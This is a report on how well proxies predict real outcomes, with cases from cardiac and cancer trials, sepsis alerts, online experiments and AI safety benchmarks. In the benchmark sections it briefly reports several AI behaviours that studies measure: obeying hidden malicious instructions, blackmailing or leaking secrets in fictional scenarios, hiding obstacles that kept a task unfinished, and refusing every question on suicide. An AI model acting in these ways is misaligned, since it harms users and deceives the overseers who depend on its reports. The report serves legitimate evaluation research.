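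One test of the adjustment used toxic comments from 25 online publications and treated each publication in turn as if its outcomes were unknown. The range based on an automatic classifier overlapped with the range based on human labels for 64 percent of publications before the adjustment and 96 percent after it. Overlap is a lenient test because wider ranges pass it more easily. The adjustment widened the average classifier-based range from half the width of the range based on human labels to 1.3 times that width. In a set of long-term experiments, overlap rose from 68 to 100 percent, and the range became 2.9 times as wide as the range based on real outcomes.

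The extra width of the interval is often justified. In their simulations, where the link between proxy and outcome varied from one setting to the next, ordinary prediction-powered inference became less reliable as the samples grew, because the margin of error shrank while the bias remained.

Five or ten past settings is a small sample for estimating a distribution of biases, and Darmon and colleagues consider such estimates unreliable with fewer than five. Even a larger sample wouldn't protect against a change unlike any of the past ones, as Wilkins-Reeves and colleagues acknowledge. If a new kind of harm makes the chatbot grader read 12 points too low instead of 3, a reading of 2 percent will mean a true rate of 14 percent, but the estimated range will still be 1 to 9 percent.

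## How often are proxies wrong in fields that later check the outcome?

Some fields eventually observe the outcome, so people can count how often the proxy was wrong. Medicine has the longest record, because regulators often approve a drug on a surrogate endpoint and ask for follow-up evidence on survival or quality of life.

### What a surrogate endpoint has to do

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must do to replace the real outcome in a trial. The treatment has to affect both of them, and the surrogate has to predict the outcome. The surrogate also has to account for the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, which is much harder to satisfy. If *Z* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the outcome, this last condition is

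P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate reading, also knowing whether the patient took the drug should not help the doctor predict the patient's outcome.

A proxy can correlate with an outcome and still fail to predict how a treatment will affect that outcome. Suppose that among untreated heart patients, 5 percent of those with many extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2 percent of those with few. A drug that removes the extra beats looks as if it should cut the risk from 5 to 2 percent. But suppose the drug also harms the heart in another way, which adds 6 percentage points to the risk of everyone who takes it. Among patients on the drug, 11 percent of those who still have many extra beats die, compared with 8 percent of those with few. Patients with many extra beats have a risk 3 points higher in both groups, yet a patient whose extra beats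 the drug removes goes from a risk of 5 percent to 8 percent. Studying the correlation within either group would not reveal this, however large the study, because that requires comparing deaths between treated and untreated patients.

Prentice's condition also covers only the treatment that was tested. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a paper on predicting long-term effects, therefore separates two assumptions. "Surrogacy" means that the relation between the short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in treated and untreated groups. "Comparability" means that this relation is the same in the new experiment as in the older data used to estimate it. A surrogate that worked for one drug can violate comparability when a company uses it for another.

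### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The made-up drug resembles two real ones. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. It enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. The investigators checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats before randomly assigning the patient to that drug or a placebo, so the drug had already succeeded on the proxy in every patient they compared.

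Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide (8.3 percent) died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*. The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, although the drugs were supposed to prevent such deaths.

Fainting, nonlethal arrhythmias and several other side effects were about equally common in both groups, so counting them would not have revealed the danger either. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people.

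*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a similar pattern in a smaller, earlier trial of another such drug, lorcainide. By the sixth week, 2 of the 24 patients still available in the lorcainide group had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the original 48 lorcainide patients had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The trial's report concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and noted that the study was not designed to evaluate survival. Part of the problem is that the arrhythmia count covered only patients who were still available, and if a treatment kills the patients with the worst readings, the average reading among the rest improves.

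CAST refuted the proxy for a high-risk group of heart attack survivors, and the size of the harm may be different in other patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far when they applied CAST's result to other heart conditions, such as cardiomyopathies, without direct evidence.

### Cancer drugs that went on sale early

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created its accelerated approval program in 1992. The program lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on the drug's effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and if the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. The usual surrogates in cancer are response rate (the share of patients whose tumors shrink by at least 30 percent) and progression-free survival (the time until the tumor grows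 or the patient dies).

In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) followed the 166 cancer drug indications (specific uses of a drug) that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. Among the 102 conversions, 34 confirmatory trials showed a gain in survival. Only 35 reported on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

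The count of 102 includes only the program's successes, because it leaves out 30 withdrawn indications. If none of those 30 improved survival, the share with a proven gain falls from 33 to 26 percent.

Two other studies count different sets of drugs. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) includes accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, regardless of what happened to them afterwards. *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) also includes regular approvals, many of which also rest on surrogates but don't require the company to run another trial.

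| Study | What it counts | Survival gain shown | Tested, no gain shown | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 102 accelerated approvals that the FDA later converted | 34 | 68, including any not tested | Included at left |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 accelerated approvals | 27 | 30 | 33 |
| Elbaz and colleagues | 277 surrogate-based approvals of both kinds, without withdrawals | 38 | 109 | 130 |

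Because of the unknowns in the last column, the share of approvals in the second study with no survival benefit could be anywhere from 33 percent, if all the unknown ones have a benefit, to 70 percent, if none do.

The fourth column also needs care, because a drug with "no gain shown" may still have a benefit. A trial may have too few patients to detect a modest effect, or the data may be too recent. Trials also often let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides some of the drug's benefit.

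Elbaz and colleagues' numbers suggest that real gains often miss statistical significance. They counted only statistically significant gains, and 74 percent of the approvals tested later failed that standard. But the median hazard ratio in the later survival results was 0.78, meaning that patients on the drug died at a rate 22 percent lower than the comparison group. Three quarters of the ratios were below about 0.89, so roughly half of the tested approvals must have had a ratio that favored the drug by at least 11 percent without a significant result. Some of those ratios surely reflect chance, and published results tend to overstate drugs' benefits, but it would be wrong to conclude that the drug was useless in all 109 approvals that failed the standard.

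Jamal, Sahvan and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal cancer drugs* that 11 of 28 trials with a surrogate as the main endpoint found longer survival. Only 7 of those 11 results were statistically significant.

A withdrawal doesn't always mean that a drug failed. The FDA approved nivolumab for certain liver cancer patients after tumors shrank in 14 percent of them. Its maker withdrew that indication after a later trial comparing it with an older drug was negative. By contrast, the maker of infigratinib, a bile duct cancer drug, withdrew it because it had trouble finding enough patients for the confirmatory trial, so nobody learned whether the drug prolongs life.

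Missing patients can also distort these surrogates, as they did in the lorcainide trial. In three large trials, everolimus delayed the growth of tumors but did not improve survival. Jamal and colleagues note that 35 percent of everolimus patients left the progression count early, compared with 20 percent of the comparison group. If the patients who left because of side effects were the sickest, the drug would appear to delay growth more than it did.

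### What early access is worth

Requiring survival data before every approval would prevent most of these false positives, but patients would wait longer for drugs that work. Tibau and colleagues cite an estimate that the program brings important drugs to market about three years sooner.

About 179,000 members of Medicare, the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over, received a drug for one of the 90 indications during the early-access period. Using a model, Naci and colleagues estimate that these patients gained 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of about five months each. The average is misleading because three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68 percent of the gain, and 41 of the 90 produced none.

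Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or $263,371 per year of life gained. US analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 a reasonable price. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma drugs and $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. These figures probably understate the program's benefits somewhat, because the model includes no gain from drugs without survival data and no improvements in quality of life.

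The proxy also looks better when we count patients instead of indications. Only 30 percent of the indications had a proven survival benefit, but those indications accounted for 45 percent of the patients.

Much of the cost comes from how long drugs that improve a surrogate but not survival remain in early access. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a survival gain reached regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. Among the breast cancer indications, early access lasted an average of 16 months for those with a survival benefit and 36 months for those without. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell to $178,728. Checking survival sooner would therefore preserve much of the benefit at a lower price, even with no improvement in the surrogates.

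### Injury rates and refinery explosions

Cancer researchers can at least count drug approvals when they estimate how often a proxy is wrong. The inquiries into the 2005 Texas City explosion explain in detail how BP misjudged its safety by relying on its injury rate, but they can't be used to estimate how often companies in general make that mistake.

Izundu reported in January 2007 that an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, had found the problem across BP's US refineries, not just at one site. The panel found that improving injury rates had misled BP about process safety, which is the control of dangerous materials.

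The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also relied on injury rates, concentrating its inspections on sites where they were high. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report, as quoted by CBS News, this had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that OSHA carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had a history of fatal accidents. Inspections should have been an independent check on BP's injury rate, but a low rate made it less likely that anyone would check whether it was misleading.

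An inquiry into one disaster doesn't provide enough data to calculate an error rate. To calculate the false omission rate, we would need to know how many refineries had low injury rates and how many of those later exploded. For the false-green rate, we would need the injury rates of many sites that had explosions.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have far more cases to count. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It alerts staff when the score passes a threshold, so the absence of an alert is the proxy for safety. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

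Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without it. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients and found an AUC of 0.63. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* reports that 2,552 of 38,455 hospitalizations involved sepsis and that the model missed 1,709 of those cases. The model therefore caught 33 percent of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and missed 67 percent (its false-green rate), even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all hospitalizations.

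About 31,500 hospitalizations had no alert, and the same 1,709 misses made up 5.4 percent of them. This false omission rate is only slightly below the overall sepsis rate of 6.6 percent, so the absence of an alert was little help to a doctor in ruling out sepsis.

Part of the gap between the developer's results and the hospital's comes from defining sepsis differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it may partly have detected that doctors already suspected an infection. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

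The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of it and found a pooled AUC of 0.65. Results varied so much between hospitals that this average is a poor guide to any one of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as, or better than, Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same visits. This is good evidence that the model improved, and it shows that a developer's figures can hold up elsewhere.

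The study reports a sensitivity of 60 percent at every site because Wong and colleagues chose each site's threshold to produce it. The threshold was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that used another hospital's threshold could get a very different false-green rate.

They also excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent.

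The choice of what to count matters even more in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. Counting each hospitalization once, they found an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62 percent and six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

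The hour-by-hour count is closer to what staff experience, since they must respond to an alert when it appears. Its results depend on the hospital and the time window. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their sites, to between 0.75 and 0.85 with a 12-hour window.

Many hospitals mute repeated alerts for a patient so that staff have fewer to deal with. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think early false alarms triggered the pause and blocked later, correct ones.

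### Short and long online experiments

The proxies described so far have done badly, but online companies report much better results. They run A/B tests on most changes, showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. The tests usually last days or weeks, but the companies care about what users do over months or years. A change that produces a short-term gain but a long-term loss would be a false green.

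*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared proxies with later outcomes at Netflix. In about 95 percent of the tests, predictions from two weeks of data led to the same decision about launching a change as two months of data did. The predictions used only earlier values of the outcome itself, so the proxy was much more closely related to the outcome than tumor size is to survival.

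The remaining 5 percent is about 10 tests, and they include errors in both directions. High agreement is also easy to get if most changes should be rejected. If Netflix had launched 20 of the 200 changes after two weeks, and all 10 disagreements were among those, half of its launches would have been mistakes despite 95 percent agreement.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought effects rarely change direction over time. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find one experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Changes in size are more common. In an experiment on the number of ads at the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

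The reversals are concentrated in a few kinds of change, especially those that affect content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's after three months.

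Netflix's comparison ended after two months, so it would have missed a reversal as slow as Facebook's. Platforms also tend to stop experiments that look terrible, so the experiments that run for a long time are not a fair sample of all changes. Sigerson and colleagues accept that public, systematic evidence on reversals is scarce. The experts' view is plausible for routine changes, but it rests partly on experience that outsiders can't check.

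A proxy can also stop predicting the outcome when people start to exploit the link between them. One participant described a company that finds that users active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it may no longer predict activity on day 60. Participants generally thought that a surrogate works only for experiments like those it came from, so one that predicts the effects of notifications could be badly wrong about the effects of a new ranking algorithm.

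### Code that passes its tests

Programmers use automated tests as a proxy for whether a change to a program is good enough to accept. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, after adjusting for the fact that they also rejected some human-written changes their projects had accepted.

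Some changes were refused because they failed to solve the problem or damaged other parts of the program, but others were refused just because they were badly written. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor normally would. The systems dated from 2024 and 2025, so the rate for current models may be quite different.

### Why the rates don't form a ranking

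| Proxy | Outcome | Counted among | Rate | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed extra heartbeats | Death | 755 patients on the drugs | 8.3% died (3.5% on placebo) | Doctors acted on the beats instead of observing them |
| Surrogates in accelerated approvals | Longer survival | 102 indications that the FDA converted | 67% with no gain shown | New drugs, with effects that the surrogate omits |
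| Surrogates in all cancer approvals | Longer survival | 147 approvals with a later test | 74% with no gain shown | The same |
| Personal injury rate | Refinery explosion | No count | None | Equipment and staffing got worse |
| No alert, first Epic model | Sepsis | 2,552 hospitalizations with sepsis | 67% missed | New hospital and a different definition of sepsis |
| No alert, second Epic model | Sepsis | 1,049 hospitalizations with sepsis | 38% missed | New hospitals, without local tuning |
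| Two-week result | Launch decision after two months | 200 Netflix experiments | About 5% disagreed | Time |
| Passing automated tests | Maintainer would accept the change | AI-written changes that passed | About half refused | AI wrote the code, and reviewers applied wider standards |

These rates have different denominators, so they don't show that online experiments have the best proxies and cancer research the worst. The Epic figures are false-green rates, calculated among patients with a bad outcome. The cancer and software figures resemble false omission rates, calculated among cases with a green reading. The Netflix figure is the share of all decisions that differed. Comparing the first Epic model's false omission rate of 5.4 percent with the Netflix figure would make the two proxies look about equally good.

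The rates in the table can't all be converted to one kind. A false-green rate for cancer surrogates would require survival data on drugs that failed to shrink tumors, and companies rarely go on to test those drugs. The bad outcomes also range from deaths to untidy code, and in the cancer rows they include drugs that may work. An average over the table would mostly reflect the choice of studies.

None of these studies reports a mismatch detection rate, which is the share of real mismatches between proxy and outcome that a second mechanism catches. The sepsis studies come closest by reporting sensitivity, but that is the share of sepsis cases the alert catches, not the share of the alert's errors that a second mechanism catches. The published error rates for bank backtests are calculated from probability theory, not from a count of models that later proved inaccurate.

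In cancer, confirmatory trials check the proxy. They led to the withdrawal of 30 of 166 accelerated approvals, but nobody knows how many of the other 136 should also have been withdrawn. Online platforms have a similar problem. Sigerson and colleagues report that companies run so few long experiments that their tests of a surrogate often lack the statistical power to detect when it fails.

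## Do AI safety benchmarks measure what they are named for?

Researchers have compared cancer surrogates and sepsis alerts with what later happened to patients. Almost nobody has made a similar comparison for AI safety benchmarks, the standard sets of prompts or tasks used to score models, so it is unclear whether these scores track harm even under ordinary conditions. If a score doesn't track harm under those conditions, there is no reason to expect it to do so after a distribution shift.

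*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the property it is named for. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for traits such as intelligence that they can't observe directly. A model's safety can't be observed directly either. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built."

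### From a refused prompt to a prevented harm

HarmBench was released in 2024. The version on HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, has 400 prompts. About half are direct requests for something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. A quarter put such a request inside a longer scenario, and the last quarter are requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Two language models grade each answer on a five-point scale, and HELM averages the grades into one score.

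The score measures how a model responds to the benchmark's prompts. A refusal prevents harm only if a real person wants to do something harmful, words the request roughly like those prompts, and can't easily get the answer elsewhere.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, show what it would take to connect one HarmBench result to a real loss. They estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo:

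annual cost = failure rate × share of queries that are jailbreaks × queries per year × chance of legal action × average damages

= 0.006 × 0.01 × 3,600,000 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000.

This estimate is meant only as an order of magnitude, and it is probably too high because it treats every jailbreak as a request for copyrighted text. HarmBench supplies only the first of the five numbers used to calculate it. If jailbreaks became ten times as common, the expected cost would rise tenfold without changing the HarmBench score.

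### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

The leaderboard gives each model a single HarmBench score, which suggests that models differ in one underlying tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the HELM results of 81 models on 398 prompts, counting an answer as a pass only if both graders gave it a perfect score.

Their method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its simplest form here, each model has one number θ for its tendency to refuse, and each prompt has a difficulty *b* and a number *a* for how sharply it separates models. Then

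P(pass) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If refusal is a single tendency, one θ per model should predict the results about as well as several would. Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80 percent of the results and used it to predict the rest. The last column below converts their measure of error, log-loss, into the probability that the version typically gave to what actually happened (a geometric mean).

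| Numbers per model | Log-loss | Probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.470 | 63% |
| One, with a minimum chance of passing each prompt | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one for each kind of prompt | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one for each subject | 0.255 | 77% |

One number is clearly not enough, though the data can't settle whether the right count is three, seven or something else.

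Most of the problem seems to come from the copyright prompts. A model can recite a song only if it memorized the song in training, so it may pass these prompts just because it did not. Performance on them correlated at only 0.45 with performance on direct requests, compared with 0.79 between direct and embedded requests. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright prompts, the one-number version gave the actual results a typical probability of 75 percent, and using separate numbers for direct and embedded requests raised this to 76 percent. The gain was small but consistent across all five of their data splits. For the remaining prompts, a single refusal score may be a tolerable simplification.

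Including copyright prompts in the average can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model passes 90 percent of the direct requests for harmful help, 50 percent of the embedded ones and 40 percent of the copyright prompts, while another passes 60, 60 and 90 percent. Both score about 67 percent overall, but the second fails on four times as many direct requests.

Combining different kinds of prompts into one score also affects comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models by overall score and found 13 prompts on which the two groups still differed more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on each kind of prompt, only one such prompt remained. The matching may have hidden some real differences between the companies, because it used the same answers that were being tested.

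These results apply to HELM's grading, and HarmBench's original scoring program might give a different pattern. But HELM Safety provides little other information about how models differ in refusal, because they pass 92 to 94 percent of the prompts in its three other relevant datasets.

### Safety scores and general capability

A benchmark can also consistently measure something other than what it is named for. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into one score, then compared that score with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Across many models, many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability. A developer could therefore improve a model's safety score by making the model bigger, and advertise progress on safety without having done any safety work.

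A safety benchmark can be valid even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably recommend fewer dangerous doses, which is a real gain in safety. But a score that correlates with capability can't show whether safety has improved more than capability alone would explain, or whether a capable model has become more willing to do harm.

Wang and colleagues, who found that a program could beat five models on R-Judge by labeling everything unsafe, also examined capability in their audit. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four benchmarks. On R-Judge, a model judges records of other agents, while on the other three it acts as an agent itself. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

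Whether R-Judge appears to measure capability depends on how the models' answers are scored. Balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a rank correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the same answers were scored by the share of harmless records the models recognized as harmless, the correlation was only 0.16.

Which models were safest also depended on the benchmark. Only 5 models completed AgentDojo, but 18 completed the other three. The table shows a selection of those 18, and a higher score is safer in every column.

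| Model | Harmless records recognized (R-Judge) | Resistance to hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Safety on harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm and least safe on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model's high score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks. If so, more capable later versions could score lower even if they attempt harmful tasks no more often.

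The benchmarks test different behaviors, so Wang and colleagues don't regard this disagreement as proof that any benchmark is invalid. But a developer who chooses a model by its score on one benchmark could choose a different model by using another.

The study's check of the scores against other behavior was weaker. After adjusting for general knowledge, it found no clear link between any of the three scores and success on ordinary customer service tasks, but with about 20 models it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The clearest link was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, with a correlation of 0.72 (interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests score compliance with harmful requests rather than harm in actual use, so this link shows only that two similar tests agree.

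Small samples of models can also produce misleading correlations. Among the first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between judging well and behaving well. Among all 18, the correlation was 0.02. In another case, among 21 models, more capable ones seemed more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behavior. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16.

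### How safety benchmarks are built

Yu and colleagues' cost estimate comes from their review of 210 safety benchmarks, first posted in January 2026. They classified each benchmark by hand and call the exact counts indicative.

| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Tests only predefined, known risks | 170 |
| Relies mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates | 166 |
| Uses a single exchange with the model | 143 |
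| Bases its definitions or proxies on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 79 |
| States which risks it leaves out | 72 |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 |
| Justifies those levels | 14 |

Only five benchmarks fall mainly into the category that includes distribution shift. This category consists of problems that machine learning researchers have documented but safety tests rarely cover.

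Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of prompts about self-harm and 95.1 percent of prompts about hate. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 in 10,000 queries concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 concerned hate. Multiplying the failure rates by these frequencies gives about 1 failure per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. This is a better estimate of how often failures occur, but a developer would still need to decide how much worse a failure on self-harm is than one on hate.

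Yu and colleagues built a benchmark for how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, taking into account severity and the number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate responses 12.5 percent of the time. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because the researchers assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A parent choosing a chatbot would want the rate of inadequate responses, while a regulator might want the burden estimate. Both measures rely on a language model's grades, which exactly matched an expert's on 77 percent of 30 sampled items. Neither measures how many teenagers came to harm.

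Safety benchmarks sometimes use the same name for different metrics. Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* and found that "safety score" can mean never leaking forbidden information in one benchmark and following medical ethics in another. The catalogue lists the code repositories of 137 benchmarks as stale.

### Medical advice with real users

The clearest evidence of a gap between a model's scores and its benefit to users comes from a randomized trial that Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such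 as a search engine.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | About the same as with a chatbot |

People who used the chatbots were worse at recognizing conditions than people who didn't, even though the chatbots appeared excellent at this when tested alone. The transcripts suggest this happened because users often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick out the right condition when a chatbot mentioned it among other suggestions.

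Developers often replace human testers with simulated ones, so Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time. That is closer to the human result than the 94.9 percent the chatbots scored alone, but a developer who relied on it would still have expected the chatbots to beat the control group.

The participants were not ill, and naming a condition in a written scenario is itself a proxy for getting the right care. The chatbots also date from 2024, and a newer chatbot that asks better questions might do much better with the same users, though a higher score on medical exam questions would be weak evidence that it would.

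The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a general "evaluation gap" in which results from pre-release tests don't reliably show how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, similarly says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the test settings.

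### What benchmarks are good for

Much of this criticism concerns claims that a benchmark's developers may never have made. HELM, for example, describes HarmBench as a measure of how well jailbreaking techniques work, and a test can be valid for that purpose without being a valid measure of danger to the public.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who develop safety benchmarks. The developers said benchmarks should ideally measure progress, allow comparisons between models and help hold companies to account, but they often didn't know whether anyone used theirs in these ways. Those in industry based their own companies' safety decisions on red-teaming, user logs and feedback rather than published benchmarks.

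All five knew that harms and users change over time, yet only one had updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others cited the cost of updating and the lack of reward for it. One said that a lack of feedback had removed the incentive to keep improving a benchmark. Five people recruited mostly through the researchers' network can't represent the field, but their account fits Solanke's count of stale repositories.

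Benchmarks are easier to defend as regression tests, which check whether a known problem has come back. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, when the company finds a new kind of failure, it often builds a fixed set of tasks around it and runs them on later models. One set tests whether a model hides obstacles that kept it from finishing a task. A much worse score than the previous model's is a useful warning, even if nobody knows how the score relates to harm. A good score supports only the claim that the failure hasn't returned on those tasks.

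Anthropic's advice addresses many of the problems that Yu and colleagues describe in their review. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company tells developers to choose metrics that capture the behavior they want to prevent, and warns against relying on refusal rates alone. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect refusal score but would not help people in a crisis. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. It also recommends testing models in long conversations, because a model that handles the first message well may comply with a harmful request by the fifth.

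Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends that developers test a model in the product where the risk arises, check automatic graders against human experts, and include at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations or 1,000 for single exchanges. These sample sizes are reasonable minimums for common failures, but by the rule of three, finding no failures in 100 conversations is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent.

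The guidance also says that simulated users are imperfect and developers should check them against real usage where possible. It does not call for comparing benchmark scores with what later happened to users. Such a comparison would require something like Bean and colleagues' trial, repeated as models and users change, and would cost far more than running another set of prompts.

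## Do tests before release predict how AI models behave afterwards?

A developer can measure how often a released AI model misbehaves in real conversations, though it can't easily observe how the model's answers affect the people who read them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the misbehavior rate with forecasts for three OpenAI models. The researchers work at OpenAI, so they could use private conversations that outsiders can't see.

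### How deployment simulation works

This method tests a new model by giving it conversations that people recently had with an older one and seeing how it answers. It has five steps.

1. Sampling. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. They keep each conversation up to that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
2. Simulation. The new model writes the next answer, in an environment that resembles the real product.
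3. Audit. An automated system searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. Forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix the instructions for an automatic grader in each category. The share of simulated answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. Check. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model. They then ask whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the expected direction, and how close the forecast was.

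For example, if the grader flags 20 of 100,000 simulated answers as harassment, it is predicted to flag 20 of every 100,000 real answers.

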